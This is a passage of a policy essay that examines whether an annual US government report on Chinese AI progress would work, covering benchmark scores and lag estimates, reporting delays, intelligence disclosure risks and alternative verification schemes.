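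Chinese companies publish their own scores when they release a model, often before any American official has tested it. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI published this claim next to its own finding that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Readers can compare the company's claim with the government's finding, which they have never been able to do for China's warhead count.

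A company that wants customers has reason to exaggerate its model's abilities, and Chinese media like to report that the gap is closing. When the think tank report appeared in translation on Huxiu, its translators warned readers that it was a product of confrontational American thinking and not objective fact, but the headline celebrated it as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing on two fronts. Chinese spokespeople usually accuse the Pentagon of exaggerating China's strength, but Chinese commentators are often glad to have an American source for China's strength in AI.

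### What testing leaves out

CAISI can test only what it can get. Chinese laboratories may have stronger models that they haven't released, and the PLA may have adapted versions for its own use that no outsider has seen. American companies are more cooperative. They gave CAISI versions of their best models with the outer filters switched off, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available. CAISI was therefore comparing some of the best models inside American companies with the best models that Chinese companies had made public, and the true lag may be shorter than it looks. (American companies also hold models back, so the error could run the other way.)

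A good score also doesn't show that an army can use the model. A language model that finds software flaws is useful to Chinese military hackers only if they have access to it, enough chips to run it and people who know what to do with the results. US intelligence would have to judge that from the same kinds of evidence it uses for the missile forces, such as intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images, in this case of data centers.

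### Adding artificial general intelligence to the report

One proposal would bring some of this work into the China Military Power Report. On 27 March 2026 With Honor Action (2026), a group that supports military veterans in Congress, asked senators to include 20 provisions in the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. One would require the Pentagon to assess China's progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, had already recommended that the US develop AGI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

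The draft would add an eleventh paragraph to the list of required topics in section 1202. The Pentagon would have to identify the Chinese companies, agencies, researchers, data centers and energy projects most relevant to AGI. It would also have to describe China's efforts to obtain foreign chips, research and model weights, and compare China's overall progress with that of American companies. Finally, it would have to assess what China is doing to prevent a loss of control over advanced systems.

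Under the draft, an AI system is AGI if it does at least as well as a human in most economically valuable mental work. The secretary of defense, after consulting the director of national intelligence, can also designate a system as AGI if it could substantially change the strategic balance between the two countries.

The performance definition is too vague to apply as written because it doesn't specify whether the human is an average adult or an expert in the task. That choice could determine whether today's best models already qualify. With Honor's next provision, on the Pentagon's own AI office, uses a stricter definition that refers to "human expert performance" across many fields, including cyber attacks and weapons research. If Congress adopted both provisions, the Pentagon would have two official definitions of AGI, and a Chinese model could qualify under one but not the other.

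The designation clause is a bigger problem because it lets the official responsible for the assessment also decide what counts as AGI. A secretary could alarm Congress by designating a Chinese system that fails every test of general ability, or keep it calm by designating nothing, although a system might still qualify by its performance.

Much of the information requested in the draft would also have to stay in the classified version. It includes methods to detect secret Chinese AI projects, for example by their electricity use, and methods to disrupt them. If the Pentagon published those, Beijing would know what to hide and what to protect. The requested information also covers how well American AI companies could protect their models from Chinese theft, and a frank public assessment would make that theft easier.

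The draft does not require the Pentagon to use any test or give a score. A sentence about a narrowing gap, like the one in the 2025 edition, might satisfy the part on relative progress. The draft does not mention CAISI's published results, which would be the obvious place to start.

With Honor's letter only asked senators for the provision, and it isn't clear whether either chamber's version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 included it. The provision was not law as of 5 December 2026, because Congress had not yet passed the NDAA.

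## Whether an annual public assessment would work for AI

Congress could order a yearly public report on Chinese AI, as it did for China's armed forces, and With Honor's draft provision would go part of the way. The case for copying the model rests on five premises:

1. The US government can observe the quantities that matter.
2. Those quantities have a unit that means the same thing every year.
3. People outside the government can catch the report's errors.
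4. The report arrives while its figures are still useful.
5. Publication does more good than harm, even if it feeds an arms race or shows the rival what American spies can see.

The Pentagon's report doesn't fully meet this standard. Outsiders can't verify its warhead total, for instance, yet they still find the report useful. An AI report could probably also be useful with a weak premise, depending on which one.

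### What the government can observe

CAISI can test the models that Chinese companies release, but unreleased models, chip stocks and training runs in progress, like warheads in storage, are harder to observe from outside.

Outsiders can estimate the size of a finished training run if the developer publishes two numbers. The run takes roughly six calculations for each active parameter (a weight that the model uses on a given piece of text) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives

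6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 calculations.

Epoch AI estimates that an updated version of DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations to train, and labels that estimate "confident". It labels its figure for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max "speculative" and has no figure for many leading American models. Even a good estimate covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

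Chips are harder to count. Satellite images show a data center's cooling equipment and power lines, and a 100-megawatt site could run roughly 70,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. But as with missile silos, the images don't show what is inside. The data center could be half empty, full of weaker chips, or used for something other than AI, such as hosting an online shop.

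The hidden quantities may also be the more important ones. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not a lead of a few months. More chips let a country run more experiments at once and, later, put more AI systems to work in the economy or the military. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, also considers total computing power the bigger advantage. If they are right, a report based on model tests would give a precise measure of the less important advantage.

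A score also doesn't show where a model's ability came from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on another model's answers). They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down; the derived part of Chinese progress would presumably slow too. No benchmark can separate the two parts, although American companies could find some of the distillation in their own usage records.

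The Pentagon also reports on things it can only partly see, so incomplete information doesn't rule out an AI report. But the AI report's writers would have to separate test results from intelligence judgments, so that readers don't trust a guess about a secret model as much as a measurement of a public one.

### A unit that lasts

Warheads are a crude unit, but a count of 600 will mean the same thing in 2030 as it does now. AI benchmarks become less useful as models approach the highest achievable score. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, an earlier version of the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. The best model scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that doesn't cheat can't score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting their results.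 Two countries' models could both score 91 percent even if one were much more capable.

Epoch AI avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. New tests can replace old ones without ending the series. But existing models' scores change when the data do. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in Epoch's table from around the end of 2025 and 146.5 in its data from September 2026. The leading models had been gaining about 14 points a year, so the revision equaled almost seven weeks of progress.

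Other indexes change more visibly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 57 points in July (*Kimi K3*, 2026) but gave its successor only 55 in October (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The successor was almost certainly not worse, since *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes particularly large improvements in coding and debugging. The firm had probably changed the tests in between. A reader comparing two annual reports based on such scores would wrongly conclude that Chinese AI had declined.

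Whether a forecast was right can depend on the choice of unit. In spring 2025, RAND expected China to match American models that year. That was nearly right by the measure in Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). But the forecast was clearly wrong by Epoch's index, where the best American model in early March had 158.6 points and the best Chinese one 148.2, a difference of almost nine months at the usual pace.

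Giving the lag in months doesn't fully solve the problem, because the answer depends on how it is measured. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.0 points. Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, was the first American model to beat that score, but it did so by two points. Epoch's trend line for the leading models crossed 151 around the end of August 2025, which makes the lag nearly eight months. Both answers come from the same scores, so a report would have to pick one method and stay with it.

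A model's score, unlike a warhead's yield, also depends on how testers prompt it and which tools they give it. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted scores for the start of 2026 on a test of fixing real software: 54 percent with low elicitation (a simple setup) and 87 percent with high elicitation (the best setup). American testers who don't know a Chinese company's best setup could easily underrate its model.

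An annual assessment could measure something that matters in its own right. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes threat simulations in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, such as a biological one, with and without a model's help. The result is the difference between the two success rates, which a member of Congress can understand without knowing what a benchmark is. But these trials are slow and expensive, so a government could run them on only a few models a year.

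Another option is to give models problems that nobody has solved, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests. No model can have seen the answers in training, and there are still unsolved problems left after models master the solved ones. But these problems are poorly suited to comparing models from year to year, because each can be used only once and some are far harder than others.

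Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to do what governments and companies expect of them. The warning seems fair for any single test. Statistical offices face a similar problem when measuring inflation, because shops stop selling the products in last year's basket. They price the old and new baskets side by side for a while and link the two series. AI testers could do the same by running every retiring benchmark alongside its replacement for a year. The result would be less reliable than a count of warheads, but good enough to show whether the gap was widening or narrowing.

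### Who could correct the report

AI fits this premise better than missiles do, because outsiders can rerun tests on open-weight models and already correct the developers. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. On Epoch's index the two models were practically level, at 157.3 and 157.7. Moonshot's results may all be accurate, but its choice of benchmarks made K3 look better than it was.

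The American half of a comparison is harder to check. In their joint test of K3's hacking skills, UK AISI and CAISI compared the model with leading American ones. Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models were unnamed. They averaged 76.2 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for K3. Outsiders can reproduce the lower figure but not the higher one, so they still have to take the size of the gap on trust. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, only the American total is public.

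Chinese companies can stop publishing their models' weights whenever they want. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own servers, and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 12 days before it planned to publish the weights. Outsiders can test a model through the company's servers, but the company can change the model or block the testers. An official American report that used the tests to embarrass Chinese companies might give them another reason to stop publishing weights, although commercial reasons would probably matter more.

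### The report's lag and China's lag

The age of the figures is the biggest problem. The 2025 edition of the China Military Power Report gave warhead figures from a year earlier. An AI report on the same calendar would come out in December 2026 and describe the models of December 2025. At 14 points of progress a year, it would be about 14 points out of date.

The latest measurement of the US–China gap comes from a reader's reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 points, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed on 23 April. The gap was therefore six months, or about seven points at the usual pace. The report would be meant to measure this lead, but its delay would leave out twice as much progress.

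Suppose both countries improve at the same speed, with the best Chinese models six months behind the best American ones. If the report's coverage ends 12 months before publication, the best Chinese models on publication day are already better than every American model in the report. A reader would still learn that China is behind those American models, when it is behind only newer ones.

The actual 2026 scores fit this almost exactly. At the end of 2025, the best American model scored about 155 points and the best Chinese one 146.5. By the following October, K3.1 Pro had scored 162, seven points above the American score that a December report would have presented as the frontier.

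The same delay does little harm for warheads. If China adds about 67 warheads a year and the United States has roughly 3,100 more than China, a year-old count of China's warheads overstates the American lead by about 2 percent.

The six-month estimate is rough because it relies on a rounded score. If K3.1 Pro's unrounded score is slightly above GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, the comparison shifts to the next American model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 when it came out on 9 June, and the gap shrinks to four and a half months. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. All of these gaps are shorter than 12 months. By Epoch's count, the lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023 and averaged seven, so a year-old report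 would nearly always have been too slow.

The best reply is that the report should give the lag in months rather than the scores, because the lag stays accurate for far longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed the American frontier by about seven and a half months when it came out in December 2025, and the same method gives six months for K3.1 Pro. A reader using the old figures in October 2026 would have been wrong by only about six weeks on the lag, but by more than 15 points on the score. However, the lag has varied more than threefold in three years, and readers would most need a new figure just after it had changed.

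Rankings go out of date fastest. In late October, Franzen reported that K3.1 Pro had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

British and American testers published their results on K3 a week after its release, so public assessments of AI don't have to be slow. If an annual AI report failed, the cause would probably be its publication schedule and the clearance process, which Congress could change.

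### What publication could give away

Governments often keep quiet about what they know of a rival. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to expose other countries' violations of international rules but fear revealing the sources and methods behind the intelligence. The same fear would apply to a secret Chinese chip cluster. If Washington published its exact size, Beijing could try to work out which supplier, official or phone line the information came from. Testing a model that anyone can download carries no such risk.

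In *Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson used declassified American documents to identify another reason for silence. US leaders hid a country's nuclear violations when they thought its progress was irreversible and would lead other countries to break the rules too. When they thought the country could still be stopped, they shared the information to reassure others and organize punishment.

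Only part of this carries over to AI. No treaty forbids training a powerful model, so China would have committed no violation to punish. The worry that news of one country's progress makes others speed up does carry over, but it is weak for released models. Moonshot advertises its scores, so the US government would have hidden nothing by keeping quiet about Kimi K3. The worry is more serious for a secret project that only intelligence agencies know about, where sources also need the most protection. Both reasons for silence therefore favor publishing test results and being careful with everything else.

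In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long examine when states reveal their own secret military capabilities. Revealing one can bring political advantage, since a weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, but disclosure also helps the rival prepare. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the rival may not be able to counter it.

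Hacking is an example of how this could work for AI. A software flaw is useless to an attacker once the owner fixes it, so an agency that reveals a flaw loses the use of it. But a model that finds flaws can go on to find others, so a government might boast about the model while hiding every flaw it has found.

The theory is more useful as a warning about the evidence on Chinese models than as a guide to whether Washington should publish what it knows, since the United States loses no weapon of its own by exposing a Chinese one. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* describes how China and Russia selectively disclose advanced capabilities to make rivals revise their military assessments. An annual American report on Chinese AI would be an obvious target. Beijing could show off one impressive system and hide its failures, or do the reverse.

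The effect on an arms race is harder to predict. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs then showed that it had only a handful, and in October 1961 the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, correctly said in public that American nuclear forces were superior. His statement helped end the "missile gap" scare at home, but some historians think it also gave Nikita Khrushchev a reason to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

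The same could happen with AI. Abu Baker argues that Chinese models are far enough behind for American companies to slow down for, say, a month without losing the lead. Someone who had read only that the gap had "effectively closed" would probably conclude that the companies couldn't slow down at all without losing it. An official, dated estimate of the lag would help people on both sides of that argument, and it seems unlikely to make the race worse than the companies' own announcements do.

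Even so, publishing claims about secret programs could well do more harm than good. Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticized advocates of nuclear transparency for taking it as self-evident that more openness brings more security. An unconfirmed official claim that China was secretly close to AGI could set off a rush that nobody could stop, because Beijing couldn't easily disprove the claim.

### Three alternatives

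The United States and China could instead make reciprocal declarations of their own total computing power and largest training runs, much as Washington and Moscow declared missiles under New START. Model tests miss these quantities. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such declarations, in which chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights they were training so that inspectors could later test a developer's account of the run. The political obstacle may be larger than the technical ones. China won't disclose how many warheads it has, so it is unlikely to open its data centers, and American companies would resist too.

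An independent body covering both countries would need less public disclosure. Carnegie and Carson argue that international organizations can act on sensitive intelligence if they can keep it secret, and in *Secrets in Global Governance* they extend the argument to commercially sensitive information, which AI companies have plenty of. They were not proposing an AI agency, but their argument also applies to one. It could test unreleased models from both countries in confidence and publish only a summary.

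The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. In 1993 the United States showed the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that sharing intelligence is risky for the agencies that give it and the organizations that receive it, but critical for effective verification.

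An AI agency would also risk theft, because a model's weights are easy to copy and a single dishonest inspector could steal them. The closest existing equivalent to such an agency is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from about 30 countries, including China and the United States. It reviews published research but doesn't test models or compare countries.

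The third alternative is for one government to test its own country's models and its rival's in the same way, as CAISI has begun to do.

| Approach | Needs Beijing's consent | Secret Chinese models | Who can check the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided annual report | no | only as intelligence estimates | outsiders, for released models |
| Reciprocal declarations | yes | yes, if China declares them | inspectors, if both sides admit them |
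| Independent body | yes | yes, if China submits them | the body's own staff |
| One government testing both countries' models | no | no | outsiders, for models they can get |

The last approach is the best available for now because it can start without Beijing and still produce a real comparison. It would also show the American side, which *Soviet Military Power* mostly left out. It wouldn't measure chips or secret models, so the government would still need some one-sided intelligence estimates. The testers belong to a government that wants American companies to win, so it would help if an ally such as Britain published its own results as well as joint ones.

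### Design choices

An AI assessment should give every figure as a range with a date. An entry for Kimi K3 could state that on 16 July 2026 the best Chinese model open to outside testing scored 157 on Epoch's index, with a 90 percent range of 155 to 160. American models had first passed 155 about seven months earlier and 160 about three months earlier, so the lag was three to seven months. Allowing for error in the American scores would widen that range. The central score gives a lag of 4.4 months, which is easier to quote but implies more precision than the tests have.

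Each finding also needs a stated level of confidence, separate from its likelihood, and a label that marks it as a measurement, an estimate or a judgment. A test score is a measurement, the size of a chip stockpile is an estimate, and a claim about what the PLA plans to do with a model is a judgment. The writers may have high confidence in the test score and very little in the claim about the PLA's plans.

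The assessment should also have a revision log, which the Pentagon's report lacks. The change to DeepSeek-V3.2's score would take one line in the log. The log should distinguish at least three reasons for a change: the testers changed the tests, found a better way to run the model, or received new information.

Publishing the test methods means giving the exact model version, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the budget for each task. Testers should run each model with both a standard setup and the best setup they can build, and report both scores. They should also name the American models. If a company shares an unreleased model on condition of anonymity, the testers can add a named public model to the same table so that outsiders have a result they can try to reproduce. Testers can withhold private questions while they are in use and publish them after retiring the test.

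The schedule matters most. Just before a new issue comes out, the latest published figures are as old as the time between issues plus the delay before publication. For the China Military Power Report, each is about 12 months, so the figures get to be about 24 months old. With a one-month delay, the figures in a half-yearly AI report would get to be seven months old, which is longer than the latest estimate of the American lead. In a quarterly report, they would get to be four months old. Test results should therefore come out at least every quarter, with a short note whenever an important new model appears. An annual volume could still cover data centers, chip factories and the PLA's use of AI, since these change more slowly and intelligence analysts need time to weigh the evidence.
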